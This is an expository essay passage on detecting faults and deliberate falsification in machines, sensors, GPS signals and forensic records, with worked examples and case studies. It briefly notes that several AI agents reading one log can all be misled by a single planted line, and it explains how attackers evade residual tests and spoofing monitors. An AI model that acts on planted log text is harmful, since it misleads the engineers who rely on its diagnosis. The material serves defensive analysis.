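Haeberlen and Kuznetsov proved that a general method can detect omission and commission faults, and that no method can detect the other two classes of fault. For non-observable faults, they construct one history with a fault and one without, which look identical to the honest machines. A detector that accuses a machine in the first history will falsely accuse it in the second. This is essentially the same problem as the one with the four units.

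In an example with four machines, F and H each send a number from 1 to 10 to D, which adds them and sends the total to K. K receives 23. The total can't be more than 20, so at least one of the other three machines is faulty, but K can't determine which. F may have sent 18, for example, or D may have added wrongly. A diagnosis that names only D could therefore be wrong, while one that names all three is less precise but certain to include a faulty machine.

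Signed messages may let K narrow this down by asking D to forward what it received. If F signed an 18, F is faulty. If F and H signed 7 and 5, D is faulty. F could sign an 18 afterwards to protect D, but that would show that F is faulty.

Detecting omissions takes more messages than detecting commissions. With ten machines, of which up to five may be faulty, the honest machines have to send at worst 7 messages for every message in the original system to detect commission faults, and 19 to detect omissions. If the honest machines must also agree on whom to accuse of an omission, the figure rises to 81.

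### Proof and suspicion

Omissions are harder to diagnose because nobody can prove them conclusively. A missing message may still arrive and clear the machine suspected of withholding it. By contrast, if a machine signs two statements that no honest machine would sign together, anyone who sees both has permanent proof of a fault.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if there is a known limit on how long machines and messages can take, honest machines can eventually be certain that an omission has occurred. But this assumes that the network delivers every message. If the engineer hears nothing from the database server and the switch between them is also a suspect, either one could have caused the silence.

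Some contradictions are hard to prove too. Tendermint is a protocol that machines called validators use to agree on the order of transactions in a blockchain, a ledger they each keep a copy of. *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) explains that if a validator signs two conflicting votes in the same round, the signed votes prove the violation, and the validator loses part of the money it deposited. But a validator may commit to one block and then back another in a later round, which the rules allow if enough other validators have backed the new block in the meantime. The two votes alone don't show whether that happened, so Tendermint does not punish the switch. Ordinary logs pose the same difficulty. If a service reports itself healthy at two o'clock and failing at five past, both reports may be true.

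Even conclusive proof of guilt helps only the machines that have seen it. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance*, point out that a protocol can guarantee that such proofs exist without guaranteeing that the honest machines agree on which machines are guilty. They add a separate recovery procedure to produce that agreement.

### How PeerReview audits machines

*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes PeerReview, a detection system that treats proof and suspicion differently. Each machine logs everything it sends and receives, and links the entries in a hash chain. It attaches a signed copy of the latest hash to every message, so the other machines can tell if it later rewrites its log.

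The machines share these signed codes and audit one another. In an audit, the auditor:

1. asks the machine for its log entries since the last audit;
2. checks that the entries match all the signed codes that the auditor has obtained from that machine;
3. runs its own copy of the machine's program on the logged inputs, and compares the results with the logged outputs.

A mismatch at step 2 or 3 gives the auditor what the researchers call a "signed confession". Any other machine can repeat the check, and PeerReview then lists the culprit as exposed. If a machine does not respond, PeerReview lists it only as suspected, and the auditor passes the unanswered request to the other machines so they can try it. An honest machine can always clear itself by answering, while a machine whose log would show a fault cannot answer without handing over that evidence.

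Suppose a storage machine accepts a file from one customer and then tells another that the file doesn't exist. If its log shows the file arriving, step 3 shows that it should have delivered the file. If it keeps a second log with the file left out, the codes it signed for the two customers will not both match the same log. If it ignores the second customer, it remains under suspicion.

When up to *t* machines may be faulty, *t* + 1 auditors are enough to detect a fault, because at least one auditor is not faulty and the others can check what it finds. Outvoting the faulty machines takes 3*t* + 1 machines. But an audit comes after the event, and Haeberlen and colleagues say that detection is not enough when a fault causes serious, irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of an important document.

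PeerReview also takes a machine's outside inputs as given. A machine that accurately logs a false thermometer reading will pass every audit, so sensors need other checks, with a separate limit on how many sensors can give false readings.

### Assigning blame for a stall

Silence is especially hard to attribute when many machines have to act together. In protocols like Tendermint, nothing gets onto the ledger without more than two-thirds of the votes. If a third of the validators stop voting, the system stalls. A slow network causes the same stall, and an honest validator whose vote is late looks just like a dishonest one that never voted.

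*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) shows that culprits can be identified if and only if fewer than half of the machines are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half of the time.

Their method divides time into periods. In each period, every machine blames the others whose expected votes did not arrive, and a machine goes on that period's blame list if a majority blames it. When the network is reliable, honest machines never blame one another, so only dishonest machines can get on the list. If the system stalls during such a period, at least a third of the machines will be on the list. This requires an honest machine to have had a turn leading the vote, so the researchers make the periods long enough that this is very likely. When the network is unreliable, honest machines may also end up on the list.

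Nobody knows which periods were unreliable. A simple rule would be to convict any machine on more than half of the lists. An honest machine can be on a list only in an unreliable period, and fewer than half of the periods are unreliable, so the rule never convicts an honest machine. But it may not convict anyone, because the dishonest machines can take turns staying silent.

The researchers solve this by dropping the lists that don't resemble most of the others. They keep a list only if it names at least a third of all the machines and shares at least a sixth of all the machines with each of at least half the lists. Suppose five of 12 machines are dishonest and the system stalls throughout.

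- In a reliable period, the list has at least four names, all from the same five dishonest machines. Any two such lists share at least three names, and the rule requires only two. So all of these lists stay in, and they remain the majority.
- A list from an unreliable period stays in only if it shares at least two names with some list from a reliable period. It must therefore name at least two dishonest machines.
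- On average, then, the remaining lists name at least three dishonest machines each. There are only five dishonest machines, so at least one of them must be on three-fifths or more of the lists. No honest machine can be on as many as half.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues also proved that protocols of this kind cannot exceed either limit. If half of the machines are dishonest, they can produce evidence against the honest machines identical to the evidence the honest machines can produce against them. If the network is unreliable half of the time, an adversary can use network delays to frame honest machines.

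A diagnosis can survive many more false sources when the evidence is a contradiction. If honest machines end up with conflicting versions of the ledger, a well-designed protocol can identify culprits from their signed messages even when all but two of the machines are dishonest.

Assigning blame for a stall is also slow. The researchers think their assumption about the network is plausible over tens of hours. That is fast enough for expelling a dishonest validator, but an engineer dealing with a checkout outage needs a diagnosis within a few hours.

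### Counting sources in a real investigation

In these results, a unit is a source that can be false on its own, so there may be far fewer units than records. The engineer's three dashboards count as one unit because they share a collector. Leaving customers aside, her evidence comes from four machines: the checkout server, the collector, the switch and the database server.

She has four machines and needs only three to survive one false source, but it also matters which machines test which. Nothing she has properly tests the switch, because the flow records come from the switch itself and the dashboards don't show where connections failed. Separate sources may also be repeating a single observation, which would further reduce the number of independent sources.

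She also has to justify the limit. If machines break down rarely and at random, she can reasonably assume that only one is faulty at a time. But an intruder who steals an administrator's password may get into all four at once. To defend a limit of one, she would need a reason why breaking into one machine doesn't give access to the next, such as separate passwords and administrators.

Five AI agents that run the same model and read the same error log are also not five separate sources, because a single planted line can mislead them all. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote would be less reliable than a single agent if each were as easy to fool as those that Pasquini and colleagues tested. If each of the five were wrong 90 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 99 percent of the time.

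Auditing an agent the way PeerReview does, by replaying its log, is also difficult. Replay works only if a program always gives the same output for the same input, and a language model's output is usually partly random. An auditor can still check whether a log line an agent quotes matches the stored record.

An engineer who can't defend a limit on the number of false sources can instead ask which sources would have to be false for her diagnosis to be wrong. If she blames an expired certificate because of the log line alone, one dishonest customer could have misled her. If she also reads the certificate from the database server and sees that it has expired, a customer alone could not have misled her. An intruder on the database server still could, by presenting an old certificate, and the checkout server would then log a genuine error about it. She still depends on one source, though it is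 much harder to corrupt than a delivery note. If the company that issued the certificate confirms that it never issued a newer one, she would be wrong only if both the database server and the company's records were false.

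## Checking readings against physics and against each other

An engineer can check a sensor's readings against the physics of the system it measures. Water that flows into a pipe junction has to flow out, and a ship can't travel 20 kilometers in a minute. A false reading will often break a rule like this, unless whoever falsified it also worked out what the other readings ought to be.

### The residual test

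A residual is the difference between what a sensor reads and what a model of the system predicts it should read. For example, suppose two pipes join into one, with a meter on each pipe and a third on the combined flow. If the true flows are 10 and 20 liters per second, the meters should read 10, 20 and 30, give or take small errors. If the first meter reads 15 instead, the first two readings add up to 35 but the third is still 30, and the difference of 5 shows that something is wrong.

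Power-grid operators run the same check on a much larger scale. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard version. The control center:

1. collects the meter readings;
2. finds the state of the grid that fits all of them best, where the state is the set of unknown quantities the operators want to know;
3. works out what each meter should have read in that state, and subtracts this from the actual reading;
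4. combines the residuals into a single number, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. Suppose the three water meters have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 liter per second. The discrepancy between the parts and the total then has a standard deviation of about 1.7. An alarm set to go off at 3.4 will give a false alarm in about 5 percent of checks. A false addition of 5 to one meter will usually set it off, but a false addition of 2 will set it off only about one time in five.

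The alarm also doesn't identify the false meter. The flows that best fit readings of 15, 20 and 30 are about 13.3 and 18.3, and each reading differs from its predicted value by the same 1.7. The first meter may read 5 too high, the second may read 5 too high, or the total may read 5 too low.

### False readings that fit the model

Liu and colleagues showed that an adversary who knows the model can avoid the alarm completely. They write the readings as

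z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is the list of meter errors, and H is a table of numbers (a matrix) that converts any state into the readings it should produce. For the pipes, H simply expresses that the first meter measures the first flow, the second meter the second flow, and the third meter their sum.

Suppose the adversary picks any false change to the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting state then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residuals become

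(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what they were before. To make the first flow look 5 liters higher, the adversary adds 5 to the first meter and 5 to the total. The readings are now 15, 20 and 35, and they add up perfectly. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the false addition contributes nothing to the residuals.

The adversary changed only two of the three meters, and any two would have been enough. Without access to the total meter, the adversary could have raised the first reading to 15 and lowered the second to 15, leaving the total at 30. In general, if *m* meters measure *n* unknown quantities, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough to produce false readings that are consistent with the rest.

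An adversary may need far fewer meters in a real grid, where each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. On that grid, four well-chosen meters were enough to introduce some error without raising the alarm, and an ordinary PC found such a set in about a tenth of a second. The adversary needed 10 meters in most cases to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value. Meters picked at random were much less useful. With a random 30 percent of the meters, an attack was possible in about 60 percent of trials on the largest grid and about 10 percent on a smaller one.

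Grid engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that support one another. But those methods ran only after the same residual test detected a problem, so they would never have started.

The adversary needs to know H and to change readings before the control center uses them. Liu and colleagues accept that neither is easy, and their simulations used a simplified, linear model of the grid. They point out that a commercial mapping system listed North America's major power lines and substations, so operators shouldn't rely on keeping the layout secret.

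Protecting the right meters is a sounder defense. The protected meters must together determine the whole state. If nobody can alter the first two water meters, they determine both flows, and any change to the third will create a discrepancy. If only the total is protected, the adversary can still raise one pipe's reading and lower the other's by the same amount.

### How many false sensors can be corrected

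An alarm may be enough when operators can stop the plant and investigate, but when they can't, they need to know its true state even while some sensors give false readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that, ignoring ordinary noise, a system can correct for any *s* false sensors only if removing any 2*s* sensors would still leave enough to determine the state.

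For example, suppose five gauges measure the temperature of one tank. The true temperature is 80 degrees, and an adversary makes two of the gauges read 95. An engineer who knows that at most two gauges are false can rule out 95, because the three gauges reading 80 would then have to be false. With only four gauges, two reading 80 and two reading 95, the engineer can't tell which pair is false. Removing any four of the five gauges still leaves one to measure the temperature, but removing four from a set of four leaves none.

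The same reasoning works for any system. Suppose two different states could each explain the readings with at most *s* false sensors. Removing every sensor that is false under either explanation, at most 2*s* in all, would leave sensors that fit both states and so can't determine which is true.

For gauges that all measure the same thing, this is the 2*t* + 1 bound for machines that test one another, but counting sensors isn't enough when they measure different things. Removing two of the three water meters leaves one, which can't determine two flows, so the engineer can detect one false meter but can't correct for it. She could correct for it with five meters, two on each pipe and one on the total, because any three of those determine both flows.

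Readings taken over time can also help, because they show how the system changes. Two position readings a second apart give information about a car's speed that a single reading doesn't. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, readings over enough time make it possible to correct for false sensors as long as they are fewer than half of the total. The exceptions can be ordinary systems, such as steady flows in separate pipes, where more readings of an unchanging flow add no new relation between the meters.

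Finding the false sensors can take a lot of computing. The most reliable method is to look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. With 20 sensors, of which up to nine may be false, there are more than 430,000 possible sets. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors with discrepancies. When several gauges measure the same temperature, this amounts to taking the median. In some systems, the faster method corrects fewer false sensors.

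Noise makes exact correction impossible, but the error can still be bounded. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) takes every group of sensors small enough to be entirely honest and measures how far its members lie from their average. Suppose the true temperature is 80 degrees, three honest gauges read 79.5, 80.0 and 80.5, and two false ones read 80.6 and 80.7. The group that agrees most closely is 80.5, 80.6 and 80.7, so an engineer who trusts it gets 80.6. Two of its readings are false, but the honest one limits the error. The three honest gauges all lie within 0.5 of their own average, so the members of the closest group must also lie within 0.5 of theirs. That group's average is therefore within 0.5 of an honest reading, and within 1 degree of the truth.

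All of these guarantees need a defensible value of *s*, and physical differences between sensors can help justify one. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that an adversary has trouble disturbing several motion sensors at once, because different types usually resonate at different frequencies. But having several sensors doesn't protect a system if its software relies mostly on one. The survey cites work showing that, in instruments that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer, interfering with a single dominant sensor changed the estimate.

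### Combining ranges instead of single values

A thermometer accurate to within 2 degrees that reads 80 gives a range from 78 to 82. Keith Marzullo devised a way to combine such ranges when some may be false. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) gives the rule: with *n* ranges, of which at most *f* are false, the combined range is the smallest interval that covers every value lying in at least *n* − *f* of them. The true value must be in that interval because all the true ranges contain it.

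Suppose four thermometers report temperature ranges of 78–82, 80–84, 81–85 and 90–94, and at most one is false. Only values from 81 to 82 lie in three of the ranges, so the true temperature must be there. The fourth reading does not affect the result.

An adversary who controls the fourth thermometer can do better by making it report 83–87. Values from 83 to 84 then also lie in three ranges, so the answer widens to 81–84, which still contains the true temperature. Each end of the answer lies in three of the four ranges, so at least two ranges contain both ends. At least one of those two comes from an honest thermometer, so the answer is never wider than that thermometer's range.

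If no value lies in three of the four ranges, at least two thermometers must be wrong. The engineer then knows that her limit on how many could be wrong was too low. She could not have learned this from an average.

A Byzantine thermometer could report 90–94 degrees to one controller and 83–87 to another. If each controller uses the middle of its fused interval, one acts on 81.5 degrees and the other on 82.5. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) proves that no single rule can bring separate observers closest both to agreement and to the truth.

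### Old readings played back

An adversary can produce readings that are consistent with each other without a model of the plant, by replaying a recording of the plant's own sensors from a normal day.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by targeting Siemens industrial control systems, is the best-known case. The security consultant Ralph Langner, who analyzed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Both the operators and their alarm software received the recorded readings, so the plant appeared to be running normally.

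A residual test will usually miss replayed readings if the plant runs steadily, because yesterday's readings differ from the prediction by about as much as today's would. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replays in 2009. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) defines a physical watermark as a secret noisy signal that the controller adds to its intended commands. The signal affects the plant's genuine readings, so a recording can be detected because it reflects an old signal instead of today's.

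In a simple invented example, a controller holds a tank at 80 degrees, and the temperature fluctuates around that with a variance (the average squared deviation) of 1. Before each reading, the controller adjusts the heater to raise or lower the temperature by 1 degree, choosing the direction by coin toss.

- The controller knows its own nudge and includes it in the prediction. Genuine readings therefore still differ from the prediction with a variance of 1.
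- A recorded reading contains the nudge from an earlier toss, while the prediction contains today's. Each adds 1 to the variance of the difference, which rises to 3.

Over a few dozen readings, the controller can easily tell a variance of 3 from a variance of 1. But the nudges also disturb the tank, doubling the variance of its temperature from 1 to 2. Half-degree nudges would raise it only to 1.25, but a recording would then produce a variance of 1.5, and the controller would need many more readings to tell that from 1.

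Researchers have mostly tried to improve detection without increasing the disturbance. Yaghooti and colleagues choose the strength of the watermark together with the time between readings, since both affect detection. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, consider plants whose exact behavior the engineers don't know, and let the controller learn how the plant responds while it runs. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) varies a delay in the controller's response instead of adding random noise, and reports a comparable or better balance between detection and disturbance in one worked example.

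An adversary who can read the commands can defeat a watermark by working out the right echo and adding it to the recording. A watermark also fails against someone who adds a false amount to live readings, as in the attack on the water meters, because those readings still contain the genuine echo. A watermark might have exposed Stuxnet's simple loop. But Stuxnet ran on the controllers that pass commands to the machinery, so its makers could have written a version that read the watermark there and matched it.

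### False satellite positions

People falsify sensor readings most often and most openly in satellite navigation. A receiver measures its distance from at least four satellites and calculates the position and clock error that fit those distances. Civilian signals are weak and usually carry no proof of origin. Someone can jam them by drowning them out, or spoof them by broadcasting stronger imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position.

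Reports of spoofing in aviation rose 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming rose 67 percent, according to figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counted about 6,000 spoofing events in one year. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* gives the year as 2024, but the RNT Foundation's summary of that article, *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), gives it as 2025 and adds that a quarter of the events happened during approach to an airport. The summary also quotes an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times more often than crews report it.

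Automatic records can miss spoofing. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses aircraft data to report 57.1 losses of satellite signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. But a successfully spoofed receiver hasn't lost its signal, and sometimes no cockpit warning appears. In February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing.

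Spoofing a whole set of satellites closely resembles the attack on the water meters. If a receiver picks up a mix of real and false signals, the distances generally don't fit a single position, but if all the signals are false, they can fit one false position perfectly. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) calls this full deception and describes the result as an "internally consistent false state".

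The same survey describes two experiments that show how much the adversary's choices matter. Researchers first spoofed three Android phones to a position 144 kilometers away. The phones picked up the false signals but often left them out of their calculations, possibly because they could still receive real signals on a second frequency and use nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi. The team then tested 18 phones, jamming the real signals first and setting the false position within 12 kilometers of the true one. Many more phones reported the false position. Both the phones and the method had changed, so the experiments don't separate the effects, but a phone's resistance to crude spoofing is clearly weak evidence that it will resist careful spoofing.

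#### Checks against other instruments

An inertial system works out an aircraft's movement from its measured acceleration and rotation, without any radio signal. Its estimates drift, so most navigation software keeps correcting them with satellite positions. The corrected estimates are therefore not fully independent of the satellite signal, and a patient spoofer can exploit the corrections.

Suppose the software moves its estimate halfway toward each satellite position and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 10 meters. The spoofer starts with a position 8 meters off. The estimate moves 4 meters, so the next false position can be 12 meters off and still differ from the estimate by only 8. With one position per second, the aircraft's estimate is 240 meters wrong after a minute, and the difference has never exceeded 8 meters. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled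 UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives the conditions under which spoofing passes this kind of monitor on drones. An inertial estimate last corrected before the spoofing began would reveal the error, but only once the error exceeds the inertial estimate's drift.

A receiver's clock offers another check, because a good clock drifts predictably and false signals often disturb the receiver's estimate of that drift. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a test for stationary receivers that detects as much spoofing as possible at a fixed false-alarm rate. If errors are normally distributed and the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, any test of this kind will detect a disturbance twice the typical error in about 10 percent of checks, and one five times the typical error in about 96 percent. A spoofer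 who knows the clock can keep the disturbance small. At the same false-alarm rate, a receiver that checks every second would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

A signal's direction is harder to fake. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so tilting an antenna strengthens some signals and weakens others. If all the signals come from one transmitter on the ground, their strengths tend to change together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) uses this difference to detect spoofing, with only the signal strengths that ordinary receivers already record. A spoofer would need transmitters in several directions to defeat this method.

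#### A test on 367,000 ships

Large ships have to broadcast their position, speed and course. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) ran a residual test on these broadcasts from more than 367,000 ships between November 2024 and February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its recent movement and flagged a report if it was more than 5 kilometers from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or put the ship on land.

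A single violation was weak evidence, since 36 percent of ships had at least one jump of more than 5 kilometers before any filtering. The researchers therefore counted an episode only if at least 70 percent of a ship's reports over 30 minutes were implausible. That left 2,663 ships, fewer than 1 percent. They then looked for places where different ships' episodes coincided and found 31 persistent hotspots, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22.

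Nobody has a list of which ships were spoofed, so the researchers can't calculate a detection rate. To check for false alarms, they ran the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1 percent of ships in the typical port and no more than 1 percent in any.

The strict rules also miss any displacement under 5 kilometers and any episode shorter than half an hour. Around the Canary Islands, at most seven ships a month met the 30-minute rule, but 403 had at least one implausible report. Still, the method found spoofing in January 2025 at the same place in the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground that May after its position was falsified.

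### Telling a broken sensor from a falsified one

An engineer can estimate a temperature without knowing why a gauge is wrong, but she needs to know the cause to diagnose the failure. Replacing the gauge solves the problem if it is broken, but an adversary who falsified its readings can falsify the new gauge's as well.

Comparing sensors that have different owners can show whether a false position comes from a fault or an attack. A faulty receiver misplaces one ship, while a spoofing transmitter misplaces every ship in range. In the typical hotspot that Raymaker and colleagues found, the affected ships sailed under 30 different flags and belonged to five types, and 72 percent of them showed the same pattern of false movement. Independent breakdowns would not match like that, and it is unlikely that so many owners conspired. EASA (2026) uses similar reasoning to map jamming. It treats poor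 position quality as a possible sign of interference only when several aircraft in the same area have it and each had a good signal earlier in its flight.

Errors that match too well also point to an adversary. Suppose the first water meter and the total both rise by 5, but the tank downstream fills no faster than before. Both meters must be wrong by the same amount, which would be unlikely if they had broken down separately. The engineer should still rule out a shared cause, such as a technician who recalibrated both meters with the same faulty instrument. A sequence of readings that repeats to the last decimal place is also suspicious, because real noise doesn't repeat. The readings may be a recording, or they may come from frozen software that keeps sending the contents of its memory.

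The engineer can also swap the sensor. Fawzi and colleagues note that their model treats a false sensor and a false communication link alike because both deliver the same readings. If a new gauge gives the same wrong temperature, the fault probably lies in the cable or the software. If the error disappears, the old gauge may have been broken, or the adversary may have stopped interfering when the technician arrived.

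When only one sensor is suspect, the readings may not be enough to tell a fault from deliberate falsification. Raymaker and colleagues put every ship whose anomalies match no other ship's into a single category, "self-spoofed or faulty". They can distinguish some of these cases using the ship's identity data. If one identification number appears with changing names and flags, several ships are probably sharing it. If the identity is stable and the position is wrong very often, they label the transmitter faulty, but a captain who constantly falsifies the ship's position would produce the same pattern.

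An adversary can copy any common failure, such as a thermometer stuck at its last value or one that drifts by a tenth of a degree a day. The genuine fault and the imitation then produce identical readings, so the engineer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a bench test of the thermometer or a record of who had access to it.

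## Reconstructing events from records that were deleted or planted

A falsified thermometer can look just like a broken one because it produces only a series of numbers. An intruder on a computer usually has more to hide. Copying a program onto a machine and running it can leave traces in the file system, the event log, the list of recently run programs and the network records. To hide the program, the intruder has to find all of these traces and change them so that they still agree. Investigators put the traces in order and look for events that could not have happened as recorded.

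### Signs of an edited record

Some recorded sequences of events are impossible. If a program is recorded as starting at 14:05 but its file is recorded as arriving on the disk at 14:10, either one of the times is wrong or a record of an earlier copy is missing.

A false timestamp can look plausible but conflict with the record's position. Programs usually add new lines to the end of a log, so an intruder who changes the time in one line without moving it will leave it out of order. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) describes a similar check for disks. Some file systems place each new file after the previous one, so a file with an old date that lies among much newer files may have been backdated.

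An intruder who changes the computer's clock shifts all later times by the same amount, so they stay in order. To detect this, investigators need a time anchor, a record that contains one time from the computer's clock and one from an outside clock, such as an email stamped by a mail server. If the two times differ by a few seconds, the clock probably drifted, but a difference of two years needs another explanation.

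An effect can also appear without its cause. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, give the example of an electronic door lock. Whenever someone walks through the door, the log should show it unlocking, opening, closing and locking. If the log shows the door opening without first unlocking, a line is probably missing. In their sample log, one passage through the door breaks this pattern. The log also has no entries after 3:12 one morning, although someone had put the lock into administrative mode, which is required to edit the records.

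In the researchers' second example, a payments database numbers its entries in sequence, and some of the numbers are missing. Entry 36821 is present, but its description appears blank. The researchers found part of the description still in the raw data. Someone had put a special character in front of it that stops the database software from displaying the text that follows.

All of these signs can have innocent causes. Programs crash before they finish writing, clean-up jobs delete old entries, and many databases skip a number when a payment fails. An investigator who finds a gap should therefore work out what would normally cause it and look for other traces of that cause.

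### A file with two creation times

Timestamps are easy to tamper with because computers can usually run well with false ones. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) points out that users can change timestamps in several ways, even while the system is running.

Suppose an intruder copies a program called update.exe onto an office computer on 3 June 2026. A new file would stand out, so the intruder changes its creation date to 12 March 2024, the day an administrator set up the computer. But Windows keeps two sets of times for each file. It displays one set in file listings, and many programs can change that set. It stores the other set with the file's name, and the usual tools for falsifying times leave it alone. An investigator might find these traces:

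| Trace | Contents |
|---|---|
| Creation time in the file listing | 12 March 2024, 09:00:00.0000000 |
| Creation time stored with the name | 3 June 2026, 14:10:22.4837162 |
| Windows's journal of file changes | update.exe created on 3 June 2026 at 14:10:22; its properties changed at 14:11:05 |
| Windows's record of programs it has run | update.exe ran on 3 June 2026 at 14:12:40 |

The two creation times differ by more than two years. The earlier one also ends in seven zeros, although Windows records times to a ten-millionth of a second. Vanini and colleagues cite research showing that some falsification tools lose this precision.

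Neither sign proves that anyone tampered with the file. An installer may copy a file's original date from a software package, and many packages store times only to the second or so. Heinzl and Nissl point out that an investigator has to rule out operations that preserve old times, clock errors and confusion between files before treating a mismatch as evidence of manipulation. If an installer ran at 14:10 and 300 neighboring files have the same mismatch, the explanation is probably innocent, but if update.exe is the only one, it deserves a closer look.

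A more careful intruder could rename the file after changing the first set of times. Many versions of Windows then copy the false times into the second set, so the two agree, but the renaming adds an entry to the journal. The intruder could delete the journal, but its absence would be suspicious, and the record of the program running would remain. The intruder may benefit more from the passage of time than from skill, because the journal's size is limited and Windows eventually overwrites old entries to make room.

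Investigators can also consider how hard each trace would have been to change. Vanini and colleagues list seven factors, including whether the user could see the trace, whether the user had permission to change it, and whether the computer had suitable software. Windows comes with an editor for its settings database, for example, but changing many other databases requires extra software, and installing it may leave its own traces.

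*Trouble With Time* (2026) lists several hacking groups that changed file times to hide when they broke in. One malicious program, POSHSPY, gave the files it downloaded pre-2013 dates to get past detectors that treat old files as safer. Another, UPSTYLE, restored a file's original times when it had finished, so comparing those times would have found nothing wrong.

### The Moscow laboratory's database

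In January 2019, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) obtained data from Moscow's anti-doping laboratory in which some records had been deleted and others planted. Earlier investigations had found that the laboratory helped hide doping by Russian athletes.

According to Vanini and colleagues, the examiners recovered old backups of the laboratory's databases, compared them with the version they had received, and listed which rows someone had added, deleted or changed. They also searched for remains of deleted rows and for rows out of sequence, and compared times in the databases with times in the file system to find backdating.

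The investigators concluded that someone had gone through 11,227 messages between laboratory staff and deleted the 25 most incriminating, according to AP. WADA (2021) says someone also planted fabricated messages to frame Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director. The planted messages supported the Russian account that Rodchenkov ran the cover-ups as a private scheme to extort money from athletes.

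The Russian side blamed system malfunctions and routine clearing of disk space. Both commonly cause missing records, but a routine clean-up would be unlikely to remove just the 25 most damaging messages out of 11,227.

In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) found "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen alterations", as quoted in Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'*. The court applied the balance of probabilities as its standard of proof (CAS, 2020). Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, strongly disagreed with the findings but did not challenge the award (RUSADA, 2021).

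### Listing deception as a hypothesis

A reader who had never considered forgery would have taken the planted messages as strong evidence against Rodchenkov. Under Bayes' rule, leaving out an explanation amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA analyst Richards Heuer described the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method for considering several explanations at once. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, and marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then tries to reject explanations by looking for evidence against them, and checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or deceptive. Heuer warned against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, at least until the analyst has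 searched systematically, since a good deception leaves few signs.

In the checkout failure, the table would show that either an expired certificate or a customer planting the log line could explain it, so the engineer would check the expiry date on the database server instead of relying on the line.

An analyst who rejects explanations only when evidence contradicts them can never reject "somebody forged the evidence", because it is consistent with any evidence. To be useful, a deception hypothesis has to include who forged which record and how. For example, if a customer planted the line through a delivery note, the shop should have an order containing that text and the certificate may well be valid, both of which the engineer can check.

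Experiments on the method have been discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up correctly and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61 percent. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method made people less likely to favor their first idea, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. Neither experiment tested whether the method helps people notice forgeries. Listing deception as a possibility is still worthwhile because of Bayes' rule, but there is little evidence that filling in the whole table makes the diagnosis more accurate.

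### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. It also disabled the ski lifts at a nearby resort.

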